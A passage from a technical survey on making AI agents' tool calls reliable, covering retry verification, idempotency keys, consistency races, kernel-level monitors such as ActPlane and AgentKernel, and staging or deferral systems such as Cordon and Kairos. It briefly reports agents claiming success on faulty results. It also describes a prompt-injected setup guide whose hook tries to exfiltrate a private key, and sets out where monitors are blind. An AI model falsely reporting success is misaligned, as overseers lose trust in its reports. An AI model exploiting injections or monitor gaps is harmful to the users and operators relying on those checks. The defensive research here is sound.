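- **Stale conflict.** The call fails because someone else has changed the data since the agent last read it, for example by cancelling the order.

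### Verify before retry, step by step

Every action has its own verifier, which queries the state and tests a postcondition. For an invoice, the postcondition is that a row exists with the right invoice number and amount. Checking only that the row exists isn't enough, because a partial write can leave fields missing.

The verifier returns *true* if the state satisfies the postcondition, *false* if it doesn't, and *unknown* if the evidence is inconclusive. For the refund, the verdict would be true if the processor's list contained it and false if a current list didn't. If the list failed to load, or might be out of date, the verdict would be unknown.

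Each call also has an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the server recognise a repeated request and apply it only once. The wrapper computes it as

*k* = hash(agent, action type, payload, time bucket).

A hash function turns its inputs into a short code, and the same inputs always give the same code. The time bucket is a period such as the current hour. (The *k* here is the key and not the kernel's records.) The algorithm then runs as follows:

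1. Send the call with key *k*.
2. Read the response. If it reports success, return success.
3. If it reports a definite failure, return failure.
4. If it is ambiguous, as after a timeout, wait a little and run the verifier.
5. If the verdict is true, return success without repeating the call.
6. If the verdict is unknown, go back to step 2, provided that attempts remain.
7. If the verdict is false, send the call again with the same key and go back to step 2, provided that attempts remain.
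8. When no attempts remain, return failure.

The verifier runs only after an ambiguous response. At step 2, the algorithm accepts any report of success without querying the state. All six failures described earlier return `completed`, so it would accept them all, as well as any partial success that the tool reports as a full one.

The last step also has a flaw. The experiments allowed one retry. If the printed loop runs only once, step 7 sends the second request and the algorithm then returns failure without reading the reply, even if the request worked. The program that Mansoor and colleagues ran may handle this differently. Either way, a request may have taken effect even when step 8 returns failure.

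Moving the check ahead of step 2 would make it cover reported successes, but would require a query for every call. Some evidence suggests this is worth doing. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that many failures on the airline tasks of τ²-bench were wrong final states with no tool error, so nothing in them would have triggered the verifier. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) studied agents that use computer-aided design software. Agents that made one attempt claimed success on a faulty result in 22 of 156 attempts. When agents had to measure the result before claiming to be done, this happened in 5 of 156.

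### What the experiment found

Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper in a simulator, where they could inject faults and compare each response with the true state. In the customer task, the agent creates a customer record, activates the customer and sends exactly one welcome message. In the invoice task, it updates an invoice row, creates a matching record and marks that record as recorded. At the high fault level, the probabilities were 35% for a timeout after dispatch, 25% for delayed visibility, 15% for partial success and 10% for a conflict. At the low level, each was 5% or less.

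Both the baseline agent and the agent with the wrapper used Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. Each agent ran 25 times on each task at each of three fault levels, for 300 runs.

| Task and fault level | Success: baseline → wrapper | Duplicates: baseline → wrapper | *p* for duplicates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer, low | 92% → 100% | 20% → 0% | 0.0502 |
| Customer, medium | 84% → 100% | 44% → 16% | 0.0622 |
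| Customer, high | 64% → 100% | 72% → 20% | 0.0005 |
| Invoice, low | 100% → 100% | 32% → 0% | 0.0040 |
| Invoice, medium | 96% → 96% | 52% → 16% | 0.0157 |
| Invoice, high | 96% → 100% | 76% → 20% | 0.0002 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the wrapper had no effect. Mansoor and colleagues write that the reduction in duplicates is significant in all settings, but two of the six *p*-values are above the usual limit of 0.05. Duplicates fell in all six comparisons, so the wrapper very probably helped.

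The size of the benefit is harder to judge, because the baseline agent took unusually few precautions. Its prompt told it to retry failed calls without checking the state and to leave out idempotency keys. The researchers wrote the verifiers by hand for a simulator whose behaviour they knew, and verifiers for a real service would probably be less accurate.

The success rates for the customer task are questionable as well. At the high fault level, all 25 runs with the wrapper succeeded, yet five contained a duplicate action. The printed postcondition tests only the customer's status and activation date, so a run that sent the welcome message twice would still count as a success.

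A separate set of runs, on the customer task at the medium fault level, compared parts of the wrapper.

| Version | Success | Duplicates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retry without checking | About 58% | About 42% |
| Check, but never retry | About 80% | About 20% |
| Check, then retry if the verdict is false | About 72% | About 28% |

Mansoor and colleagues conclude that the check accounts for most of the gain and that each retry is another chance to go wrong. But the success and duplicate rates add up to 100% in every row, which suggests that these runs counted a duplicate as a failure, unlike the main experiment. If so, every run without a duplicate succeeded, even in the version that never retried. Retries would then have had nothing to repair, so the comparison can't show how useful they are when calls fail.

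*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested a version of the wrapper on four newer models in LIMBO, a simulator with six services and a complete record of every effect. Li measured the share of episodes in which each required action happened exactly once. The wrapper changed this share by at most one percentage point for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and raised it from 59% to 62% for the weakest model. The stronger models already queried the state before retrying, partly because their instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once.

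Some client libraries automatically resend a request after a timeout, before the model sees any error. Turning on this behaviour cut the share of exactly-once episodes across the four models from 72% to 50%, a drop much larger than the improvement from the wrapper.

### Queries that come too early

Many services store several copies of their data, and a change reaches some copies before others. Under eventual consistency, all copies agree in the end if no new changes arrive, but a query made soon after a change may reach a copy that doesn't have it yet. The processor could make the refund and still return a list without it. The verifier would then return false, and the kernel would repeat the call even though it had worked.

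In LIMBO, some services have strongly consistent queries, which always reflect the latest changes, and others have eventually consistent queries, which lag by two or three minutes. Li looked at cases where the write had succeeded, the reply was lost and the agent queried the state before any retry. Duplicates occurred in 0.8% of these cases under strong consistency and in 13.4% under eventual consistency.

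The effect may also not have happened yet. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, distinguish three situations in which a query after a timeout can find nothing:

- The first request failed and is over.
- It is still running and will take effect later.
- It has taken effect, but the query reached old data.

A retry is right in the first situation but creates a duplicate in the other two. The empty list is consistent with all three, so a verifier should return false only if it can rule out the last two, and unknown otherwise.

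Li proves that no policy based only on queries can handle every late request. Suppose the kernel always makes the refund within 10 minutes, even if the first request is lost. When that happens, it must send a second request before the 10 minutes are up. Now suppose the first request is slow and takes effect after 11 minutes. Until then, every query gives the same answer as if the request had been lost, so the kernel again sends a second request, and the customer gets two refunds. In general, if the policy finishes within time *T* and queries lag by λ, it creates a duplicate whenever the first request takes longer than *T* + λ.

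Waiting works if the longest possible delay is short and known. In one LIMBO experiment, every late request took effect after 90 seconds, and a policy that queried after waiting 120 seconds was right in 99% of episodes. When delays varied from 40 seconds to 2 hours, a policy that waited an hour was right in only 84%, and the average episode took about 50 minutes.

The ability to query can even make agents overconfident. Stronger models created duplicates in 28% of faulty episodes with strongly consistent queries and in 31% with eventually consistent ones, but in only 13% when the service offered no query. Without a query, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who always knew what had happened. Real support staff might not know.

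### What idempotency keys add

With a key, the kernel can repeat a request without knowing what happened to the first one. If the slow refund and the retry have the same key, the processor applies whichever arrives first and ignores the other. When Li changed the simulated services to accept a key for every write that wasn't already safe to repeat, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents repeated late requests with their original keys 432 times without creating any duplicates.

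Keys also handle redelivery, where the network delivers one request twice. The tool reports success, so nothing prompts the model to check for a duplicate or triggers a verifier that runs only after errors. Redelivery caused duplicates in 74% of episodes under the original contracts and in 7% once keys were available.

This protection works only if the server supports keys and the first request already has one. In 56 cases an agent added a key only on the retry, and 68% of these led to duplicates. The retry must also have the same content as the first request and arrive before the server deletes the key, which happens after 24 hours in the contract *RetryBench* uses.

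Having the kernel choose the key is safer than leaving the choice to the model. Liu, Liu and Lu gave GPT-5.6 Luna the correct key for a retry and an invalid one. The model retried with the correct key in 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid key a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". Two larger models from the same family chose correctly every time. This was a small test with artificial distractions, but a kernel that stores the key with its record of the call avoids the problem.

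With one-hour buckets, Mansoor and colleagues' formula gives a refund request at 10:59 and its retry at 11:01 different keys, so the server treats them as two refunds. Also, a customer who is owed two equal refunds on the same order in the same bucket would get only one. A kernel can avoid both errors by generating a random key for each intended refund and reusing it for every attempt at that refund.

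An idempotency key guarantees at most one refund, but it doesn't guarantee that the refund happened or was correct. If the processor wrongly records the first request as complete, repeating the request with the same key may return the stored answer without issuing the refund.

### Changes between check and use

Even if a query is accurate, the state can change before the kernel acts on the result. Suppose the kernel correctly finds no refund on order `A-1042`, and a human colleague issues one a second later. If the kernel then retries, the customer is refunded twice. The key doesn't prevent this because the colleague's request has a different one.

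Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes it as a validated state that drifts until the action based on it is stale. An attacker can cause the change deliberately, for example by swapping a configuration file after the agent has inspected it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a set of 66 tasks to measure such races in agents. They reduced the rate of vulnerabilities in executed runs from 12% to 8% by combining prompt rewriting, monitoring the state for changes, and fusing the check and the action into one tool.

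The kernel can shorten the gap by querying immediately before the retry, but only the server can close it. A conditional request such as "refund 40.00 if this order has no refunds yet" lets the processor test the condition and make the refund in one indivisible step.

### Who answers the query

A read-back check is only as reliable as the component that returns the state. Suppose the server that provides `refund_order` also provides `get_refund`, and the shop left both connected to the payment processor's test system. `refund_order` creates a test refund and `get_refund` finds it, so the check passes even though the customer receives no money.

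A faulty or malicious server can return the same response whether or not the refund exists, as in the two identical refund runs compared earlier. The kernel should therefore query the payment processor directly, with its own read-only credentials, rather than through the tool's server or its cache.

This shifts the shop's trust to the processor. The processor's list shows what it believes it paid, which may differ from what reached the customer's bank account. The shop can't read that account, so it has to rely on the processor or wait for a bank statement.

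A query can also return the wrong data without any dishonesty. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested 15 public research interfaces with plausible mistakes such as a slightly wrong filter name. Eleven of them returned a success status and the wrong data for at least one mistake. Often the interface ignored the filter and counted everything, which in one case made the count 691 times too large. If a processor ignored the order number in the kernel's query, it would return refunds for the whole shop. A verifier that looked only for a refund of 40.00 would then probably find one belonging to another customer.

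The simplest defence is to check that every returned record is for order `A-1042`. When an interface returns only counts, Dip and colleagues test whether they are consistent:

*N*(condition) + *N*(not condition) = *N*(all).

If the shop has 500 refunds and the interface ignores the condition, all three queries return 500, so two of the counts don't add up to the third as they should. SilentGuard withholds any count that fails this test twice. On the kind of fault it targets, this reduced wrong answers from 74.0% to 1.7% across seven open-weight models, mostly because the agents then said they couldn't determine the count. When the same test only produced a warning, 70.1% of answers were still wrong. A kernel that detects a missing refund should therefore block the retry, not just advise the model against it.

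SilentGuard sends its extra queries to the same interface, so it misses any fault that keeps the numbers consistent. For example, its checks would pass if the interface were reading from a complete but separate test database. Dip and colleagues also list a rule that a later read must return what the agent wrote, but they didn't test it.

### Checking that nothing else changed

Queries differ in how much of *E* they test. The table applies three queries to the six failures described earlier, assuming the answers are accurate and current.

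| What happened | Does `R-77` exist? | Is there exactly one new refund, with the right order, amount and status? | Did anything else change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No refund | Catches | Catches | Misses |
| Refund on the wrong order | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| Refund of only 25.00 | Misses | Catches | Misses |
| Two refunds | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| Overwritten address | Misses | Misses | Catches |
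| Refund later failed | Misses | Catches | Misses |

The second query needs the processor's list from both before and after the call. The third query tests a frame condition. A kernel needs both queries to catch all six.

Agent benchmarks have the most developed methods for reading state back, because they often grade the final database rather than the agent's account of its work. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline. The tasks are designed so that each has only one correct final database. The agent passes only if its replies contain the required information and its database is identical to the correct one, so a single stray write makes it fail. Yao and colleagues say that passing may not be enough for success, since an agent can reach the right state without first asking the customer to confirm.

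Later benchmarks extended the idea. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), τ²-bench added telecom tasks in which the customer can also call tools, so the agent isn't the only one changing the state. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) requires an exact match with the final database in up to 1,000 tasks across ten domains. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final state of 507 business cases with a correct state and detects duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects.

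Some evaluations test only for the requested result. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), an agent passes if the requested state exists, even if it also created a second record. The study separately audited the agents' write requests for such unwanted changes, and it names AppWorld and AutomationBench as benchmarks that do test for them.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) states a frame condition without requiring a complete correct database. Its system copies every table before and after a task and computes which records were added, deleted or modified. The task's author lists the expected changes and the fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. Any other change fails the task. For the refund, the author would expect one new refund and one higher balance. The overwritten address would show up as an unexpected modification and fail the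 task, even though nobody had thought to forbid it. τ-bench also catches changes to unrelated data, because it requires an identical database, although *Agent-Diff* claims that it misses them.

A kernel can't simply copy this method. A benchmark starts from a known state, and usually nobody else is writing to the database. In a live shop, other customers place orders while the refund runs, and each order would look like an unexplained change. The payment processor won't give the shop a copy of its database either. As a compromise, the kernel can compare only the records most at risk, such as this customer's profile, orders and refunds. That would catch the overwritten address but not damage to another customer's record. Unless the kernel stages the effects first, it also finds damage only after it has happened.

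Comparing two states also misses anything done and then undone between them. If the agent charges a customer twice and then refunds one charge, the final balance can be right. Li therefore counts every effect in the simulator's record, including those the agent later reversed. For the same reason, a shop gets better evidence from its payment processor's transaction history than from the current balance.

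### False alarms in 1,000 refunds

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the shop makes 1,000 refund calls. Every call returns `completed`, but in 50 of them the processor did nothing. A read-back check finds 90% of these silent failures and wrongly flags 2% of the good refunds, mostly because of delayed data.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 silent failures | 45 | 5 |
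| 950 good refunds | 19 | 931 |

The check catches 45 failures, misses 5 and raises 19 false alarms, so about 70% of its 64 alarms are correct. If the kernel repeats every flagged call without a key, and the repeats work, 45 customers get their missing money and 19 get a second refund. The second refunds cost the shop 760.00, and the number of wrong outcomes falls from 50 to 24.

The same check would do more harm than good if failures were rarer. With 5 silent failures in 1,000 calls, it would find 4 or 5 and wrongly flag about 20, so most retries would be duplicates. For *f* failures in 1,000 calls, repairs and duplicates are equal when

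0.9*f* = 0.02(1,000 − *f*),

which gives *f* ≈ 22. Below that rate, blind retries create more duplicates than they repair.

Some real checks raise many more false alarms. Dip and colleagues gave a language model the results of their consistency queries, and it flagged 82.4% of faulty runs and 13.9% of clean ones. Those runs involved counts, not payments, but at the same rates a check of the 1,000 refunds would find about 41 failures and wrongly flag about 132 good refunds. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) had a similar problem in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. Their early monitor used a language model to judge whether an agent's answer was fabricated, and of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones. Kaynar and colleagues replaced most of the model's judgement with code that compares the answer with the tools' outputs.

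An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate before paying again. A second query after the longest documented delay should clear many of the 19 false alarms, since delayed data caused most of them. If the refund is still missing and the processor accepts keys, the kernel can repeat the request with the original key, which would also prevent a second refund if the first is merely slow. Without keys, the kernel should pass the remaining cases to staff, who would have at most 64 refunds to look up instead of 1,000.

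## Monitoring effects at the operating system and holding them before commit

A read-back check finds damage only after it has happened. A monitor in the operating system can instead track what a tool does while it runs, and staging can hold a call's effects in a provisional copy until the kernel accepts or discards them.

### What the operating system can see

To open a file, connect to another computer or start another program, a program makes a system call to the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the machine. (An action kernel is different and usually runs as an ordinary program.) A monitor attached to the operating system's kernel can observe a tool's files, network connections and child processes (the programs it starts) without relying on the tool's report. On Linux, such monitors often use eBPF, which lets an administrator load small programs, or probes, into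 the operating system's kernel and run them when particular events occur.

Suppose `refund_order` runs on the shop's own computer. In a normal call, the monitor would record the tool reading its settings, sending a few hundred bytes to the payment processor and receiving a reply. If the tool returned `completed` without sending the processor anything, the result must be false, even though it passes both the output schema and the contract. The monitor would also reveal that a tool was still connected to the processor's test system, if the test system has its own address. But if the tool runs on someone else's server, the shop's monitor can record only the traffic to that server.

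### ActPlane

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor of this kind for coding agents. They first studied the instruction files that developers write for these agents in 64 popular projects, and found 1,361 statements that required, forbade or limited the agent's actions.

| What a monitor must examine | Share of statements | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's reasoning or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
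| The contents of files | 38% | Prefer one way of declaring variables |
| One event | 29% | Never push to the main branch |
| Several events and their order | 16% | Run the tests before committing |

ActPlane covers the last two rows, or 45% of the statements. It doesn't inspect the contents of files, so it can detect that an agent changed a file but not whether the change was correct.

A rule for the last example looks like this:

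```
kill exec "git" "commit" unless after exec "go" "test" exits 0
```

ActPlane stops a Git commit unless the test program has already run and reported success. A check on tool calls could miss a commit made inside a script, because the call names only the script. ActPlane catches the commit because the script starts Git as a child process. It can also track data by labeling files and processes. If a process reads a file of passwords, it picks up that file's label, and a rule can forbid any process with the label from using the network.

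Only about a quarter of the statements that a monitor could check specified exact commands and paths. ActPlane therefore lets the agent write many of the rules, because the agent has read the project and can find out which command runs the tests. The agent can add restrictions but can't weaken rules loaded before it started.

On a benchmark based on the study, ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as each of four alternatives. One alternative also used information-flow rules in the operating system's kernel but gave the agent no feedback. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the agent which rule it broke and how to comply, whereas an ordinary operating system returns only an error code.

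ActPlane also ran on 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks, with safety rules that an agent had generated beforehand. It prevented 78 of the 106 unsafe actions that occurred without it (74%), but interfered with 16% of the tasks that had been safe. It slowed agent workloads by 1.9%, and slowed compiling an operating system's kernel by up to 8.4%.

### AgentKernel's layers

ActPlane's rules apply to a session or a group of processes. Zou and colleagues' AgentKernel design also determines what the tool may access on each call.

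| Layer | When it acts | What it examines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | Before the call | The tool, its parameters and the agent's permissions |
| Language model | Before the call, if the rules can't settle the matter | Whether the action fits the user's goal |
| Operating-system probes | During the call | Files, network connections and address lookups |
| Plan and trace comparison | After the call | The recorded calls and the agent's stated plan |

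Before a tool starts, a privileged program computes an allowlist of the file paths and network addresses that this call may use. It installs the list in eBPF probes, which apply it to the tool and all its child processes, and it pauses any process that goes outside the list. For `refund_order`, the list might contain one settings file, the shop's database and the payment processor. The probes would stop a tool that uploaded customer data to an outside service, but not one that overwrote the customer's address through the database connection it needs for the order.

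Zou and colleagues have not yet measured this design's coverage or overhead. ActPlane's results suggest that the probes themselves can add little overhead, but AgentKernel also has to install and remove a list for every call. Its designers say it is an open question how much delay this causes when many tasks run at once.

### Traffic to the processor is not a refund

A monitor can record that `refund_order` sent 900 bytes to the payment processor and received 300 in reply. Encryption normally hides the contents. Some monitors decrypt the traffic, and could confirm that the tool requested 40.00 for order `A-1042` and that the processor returned `completed`. This would expose a tool that returns made-up results or requests the wrong amount. But the processor could send the same reply without moving any money, and the shop has no monitor on the processor's computers.

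*Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) makes an argument similar to the one about the two identical refund results: a monitor can't reliably distinguish an acceptable history from an unacceptable one if it sees the same events in both. Adding probes reduces the number of such pairs, but a false answer from the payment processor still looks the same as a true one. The kernel still needs a read-back check for effects on other companies' systems.

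Recording system calls in more detail doesn't show why the agent made them. Zou and colleagues point out that a file write based on sound information and one based on a poisoned memory look identical at the operating system level.

### Staging a task with Cordon

A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Cordon applies this idea to an agent's whole task. Suppose the support agent has to add a note to a local order file, refund 40.00 and email the customer. A task like this would run as follows:

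1. Cordon opens a transaction for the task and attaches every tool call to it.
2. The note goes into a shadow copy of the order file. If the agent reads the file again, it sees the note, but nobody else does.
3. The refund request and the email go into an outbox. Each entry includes the destination, the content, an idempotency key and a record of the earlier results that influenced it.
4. When the task is ready to commit, Cordon checks the file changes, the waiting actions, their sources and the agent's permissions together.
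5. If the checks pass, Cordon copies the note to the real file and releases the refund and the email. If they fail, it discards all three. An action that needs someone's approval stays in the outbox.

Judging the steps together can reveal a problem that no single step shows. In the main example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and drafts a chat message to its team. Reading logs and messaging colleagues are both normal, but this message may reveal the key. Cordon records that the message came from the summary and the summary from the logs, so it can block the message even if the exact key no longer appears in it.

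Staging gives the kernel a provisional *S'* for local changes, so it can test a frame condition before committing them. In one of Chen and colleagues' cases, a cleanup command stayed inside its permitted folder, but Cordon discarded the staged result because it contained more deletions than the policy allowed. If the shop kept its customer records in local files, the kernel could detect an overwritten address in the same way.

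The refund has no provisional *S'*, because the processor hasn't received the request. Before commit, the kernel can check only that the request is the right one. It has to release the request before it can check whether the refund happened.

### How Cordon performed

Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows that each contained a risky effect, such as a change to a sensitive settings file or a mass deletion. Without protection, the agent committed the effect every time. Cordon stopped it in all 45 workflows. Adapters imitating existing defences, such as sandboxes and output filters, stopped it in 14, detected it too late in 5 and missed it in 26.

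The comparison with existing defences is weaker than it looks from these totals. The workflows combine nine kinds of defence with five kinds of risk, and each workflow seems to have faced only one kind of defence, so 14 out of 45 is a total across different defences rather than the score of any one of them. The researchers also chose risks that develop over several steps, which are the kind Cordon targets.

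Cordon didn't noticeably reduce agents' success on ordinary tasks. On a subset of τ-bench, agents solved 90.0% of tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, they solved every task with or without it.

The risky workflows took 25.6 seconds on average without Cordon. With Cordon, they took 31.4 seconds when every risky transaction was approved, including the wait for approval, and 23.6 seconds when every one was rejected. The rejected runs were faster mainly because they ended early, so the shorter time isn't a gain in efficiency. Cordon's own work accounted for 22% to 23% of the running time, excluding approval waits.

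A separate test measured rollback, which removes a failed step's changes. The test ran five scripted failures three times each, without a language model, and compared rollback with commands in Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their files.

| Method | Median rollback time | Median differences left | Runs that could resume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cordon | 4.2 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
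| Git restore | 11.0 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.3 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.7 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The first two Git commands left behind files that Git wasn't tracking. Adding the clean command removed them but didn't restore changed file permissions. Cordon's rollback is fast partly because Cordon does the bookkeeping beforehand. The full sequence of failed step, rollback and resumption check took longer with Cordon (179 milliseconds) than with Git (100 to 111 milliseconds).

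Cordon's prototype copies the working folder to run a command, so commands start more slowly in large projects. To save time, its snapshots leave out some folders, including the one where Git stores a project's history, so Cordon may miss changes there. It also can't stage the effects of tools it doesn't mediate.

### Deferring doubtful effects with Kairos

Staging a whole task delays every external action, including harmless ones. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) holds only the effects that a policy can't settle. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine, which it monitors from the host computer. File changes go to a separate layer over the original files, and network requests go through a proxy that decrypts them. Tools have to use these channels, and so do scripts that the agent writes.

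For each effect, the monitor applies three rules:

- If the policy forbids the effect, the monitor refuses it.
- If the values that steer the effect come from trusted sources, and its destination may receive the data it contains, the monitor releases it.
- Otherwise, the monitor defers it.

The steering values include the destination, the recipient and the command to run, but not the whole text of an email. A value counts as trusted if it matches one from the user's task or from a trusted source, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. Suppose the shop's order database is a trusted source but customers' messages are not. A refund to an account number found only in a message would be deferred, while a refund to the account in the database could go ahead.

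After a deferral, the agent continues on provisional state. A separate decision-maker, a person or a language model, later releases or refuses the held effects. The decision-maker sees the task, the trace so far and the source of each value, and can't release anything the policy forbids.

Deferring a decision can produce better evidence for making it. In the main example, a coding agent follows a setup guide's instruction to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone commits code. Many projects have legitimate hooks, so the monitor defers the file write and keeps the hook only in provisional files. The agent continues and makes a commit, which runs the hook. The hook tries to send a private key to an outside server, and the attempt is blocked under the policy. The decision-maker then has good reason to discard the hook.

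### How Kairos performed

Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 cases in which the data contains a prompt injection. The agent and the decision-maker both used GPT-4.1.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Mark untrusted text | 49.2% | 81.7% | 54.2% |
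| Repeat the user's task | 44.6% | 87.6% | 63.7% |
| Detect injections with a classifier | 9.5% | 40.1% | 24.0% |
| Progent: restrict tool calls to a policy derived from the task | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL: follow a program derived from the task | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

When the researchers made Kairos refuse every doubtful effect instead of deferring it, about as many attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks in runs without an attack. On AgentDojo, then, the policy provided most of the security, and deferral let the agent complete more tasks.

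On AgentDyn, which has 60 open-ended tasks and 560 attack cases, Kairos reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 37.8% to 1.7%. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 55.5% to 37.1%, because later steps often depended on a held effect. In a third benchmark, where the attacker rewrote its injections over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded with Kairos, 7.7% with Progent and 52.4% without a defence.

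These results test the decision rules more than the virtual machine, because the benchmarks simulate their tools in memory and an adapter converted each call into an event for the monitor to check. Each configuration ran only once. In separate timing tests of the real mechanism, Kairos added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request. The decision-maker's model calls raised token use on AgentDojo by 18% without an attack and 34% under attack.

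The evaluations of Cordon and Kairos test whether the system stops an effect that shouldn't happen, but they don't measure how often a tool returns `completed` without doing anything. To catch a missing effect, the kernel would also have to compare the result with what the tool put in the outbox or the provisional files. If `refund_order` returned `completed` but the outbox contained no refund request, the kernel could reject the result before commit.

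### Effects that nobody can take back

How long a kernel can hold an effect depends on where the effect happens and on whether the agent needs an answer.

| Action | Before commit | After commit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change a local file | Change a copy | Restore the old version |
| Update a local database | Keep the transaction open | Restore the old record, if nobody has relied on the new one |
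| Send an email | Hold the message | Send a correction |
| Request a remote refund | Hold the request | Ask for the money back |
| Ask an outside server for data the agent needs | Decide before sending | Nothing can recall the request |

Hempel and colleagues let the monitor hold a request if its answer would only confirm success. The agent receives a stand-in answer in the meantime. If the agent needs the actual data, the monitor has to decide on the request immediately. A refund can fall between these cases. The agent can update a local note without the processor's answer, but it needs that answer to include the refund number, `R-77`, in an email.

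Kairos must decide on a held request before anything based on the stand-in answer leaves the machine. For example, it must decide on the refund before an email confirming it can be sent. The prototype can also have only one group of held effects open at a time, so another doubtful effect forces it to decide on the earlier ones, perhaps before useful evidence has appeared.

Holding a request also lengthens the gap between check and use. A colleague might refund the same order during that gap, so the kernel should repeat its checks immediately before releasing the request. It should also recheck local files before committing changes to them, because copying an old provisional version over a newer original could itself overwrite the customer's address.

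Once an effect has been released, the only remedy is a compensating action, a new action meant to offset it. Chen and colleagues trace this approach to sagas, a 1987 method for long database operations that pairs each completed step with a compensating one. Some agent systems have adopted it. According to Hempel and colleagues, Atomix distinguishes between effects it can buffer, effects it can compensate for and effects nobody can undo, while GoEx attaches compensating actions to individual tools.

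Compensation doesn't restore *S*. If the shop refunds the wrong customer, it can ask for the 40.00 back, but the customer may refuse or may already have spent it. A corrected email doesn't erase what the recipient read in the first one. The compensating action is itself a tool call, so it can also fail silently. The kernel should query the processor before it compensates, because if it tries to recover a refund that never happened, it may take 40.00 from a customer who received nothing.

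A crash during release makes this harder, because the kernel may have sent the request without recording the response. Cordon can use a saved list to complete or discard its local changes. It resends an external action only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete. Otherwise, it marks the action for audit or compensation.

### Telling the agent about a refusal

Discarding a held effect restores the files but not the model's context. Suppose the kernel answers the refund request with a stand-in result whose status is `completed`, and later refuses the request. `completed` is still in the model's context, so the model may tell the customer the money is on its way. The kernel would then have caused the kind of silent failure it is supposed to catch, with a result that passes the output schema.

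The status `pending` would also be wrong, because in the shop's schema it means the processor has accepted the refund. An accurate stand-in needs another value, such as `held`, but the schema allows only three values. The shop would have to add one, or the kernel would have to report the hold in a separate message.

Kairos can't remove the stand-in from the agent's context, because it works with agents whose internals it can't access. When it refuses a held effect, it sends the agent a notice listing what didn't happen. The notice tells the agent to continue with the rest of the task, and that it may try again only if the task explicitly requires the effect. Hempel and colleagues believe this notice helps agents return to the user's task after following an injection, which may partly explain why more tasks succeeded under attack with Kairos than without it.

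The kernel's explanation can be as vague as KAIJU's and still report accurately what happened, since "the refund was not sent" does not reveal which rule stopped it. The agent also needs to be told about failures after release. If the kernel approves the refund but the processor declines it, the processor's response has to replace the stand-in.

Frequent holds reduce task completion even when the agent receives accurate notices. On AgentDyn, tasks that had to continue past one held effect kept 90% of their completion rate, and tasks that had to continue past two or more kept 62%.

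### Trial runs in a simulator

For a remote tool, an agent can rehearse its calls before making them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gecko*, built a simulator for this purpose. It doesn't run the real tools. Given a task, it works in these steps:

1. Rules check each call against the tool's input schema, and a language model checks requirements that appear only in the description, such as that a company must be identified by its stock-market symbol.
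2. A model writes a plausible result that fits the output schema and the simulated state.
3. A model updates a short text summary of that state, for example from three apples in a shopping cart to two.
4. Another model compares the summary, calls and results with a checklist for the task. If anything is missing, the agent tries again from the original simulated state.
5. When an attempt succeeds, its plan goes to the agent as guidance, and the agent then does the task with the real tools.

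On BFCLv3, a tool-calling benchmark, rehearsal raised GPT-4o's score from 76.9% to 84.6% and Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 80.0% to 85.2%. The argument check caught every format error, but only 63% to 71% of correctly formatted arguments with the wrong meaning, depending on which model did the checking.

To estimate the error that simulation introduces, Zhang and colleagues had their judge assess the same GPT-4o attempts twice, once with results from real tools and once with simulated results. The benchmark had already marked each attempt as a success or failure.

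| Results given to the judge | Successes it accepted | Failures it rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From real tools | 96.7% | 87.5% |
| From simulated tools | 91.3% | 87.5% |

Simulation made the judge reject about 5 more good attempts in every 100. The judge accepted one in eight failed attempts with or without simulation. The real tools in this test belonged to the benchmark, so they probably behaved much as described. The gap could be larger for live tools.

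Gecko builds each simulated tool from the real tool's description and schemas, so the simulation can be wrong wherever the description doesn't match the real tool's code. If `refund_order` is described as requiring a supervisor's approval but actually pays immediately, the simulator will probably show the refund waiting for approval. Staging avoids this error for local effects because it runs the real tool on a copy.

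The simulator also has no access to the payment processor. A rehearsal could reveal that the agent chose the wrong order or forgot to email the customer. But if the real processor would accept the request and not issue the refund, the simulated refund will probably still return `completed`.

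## Receipts, attestation and testing of the tool itself

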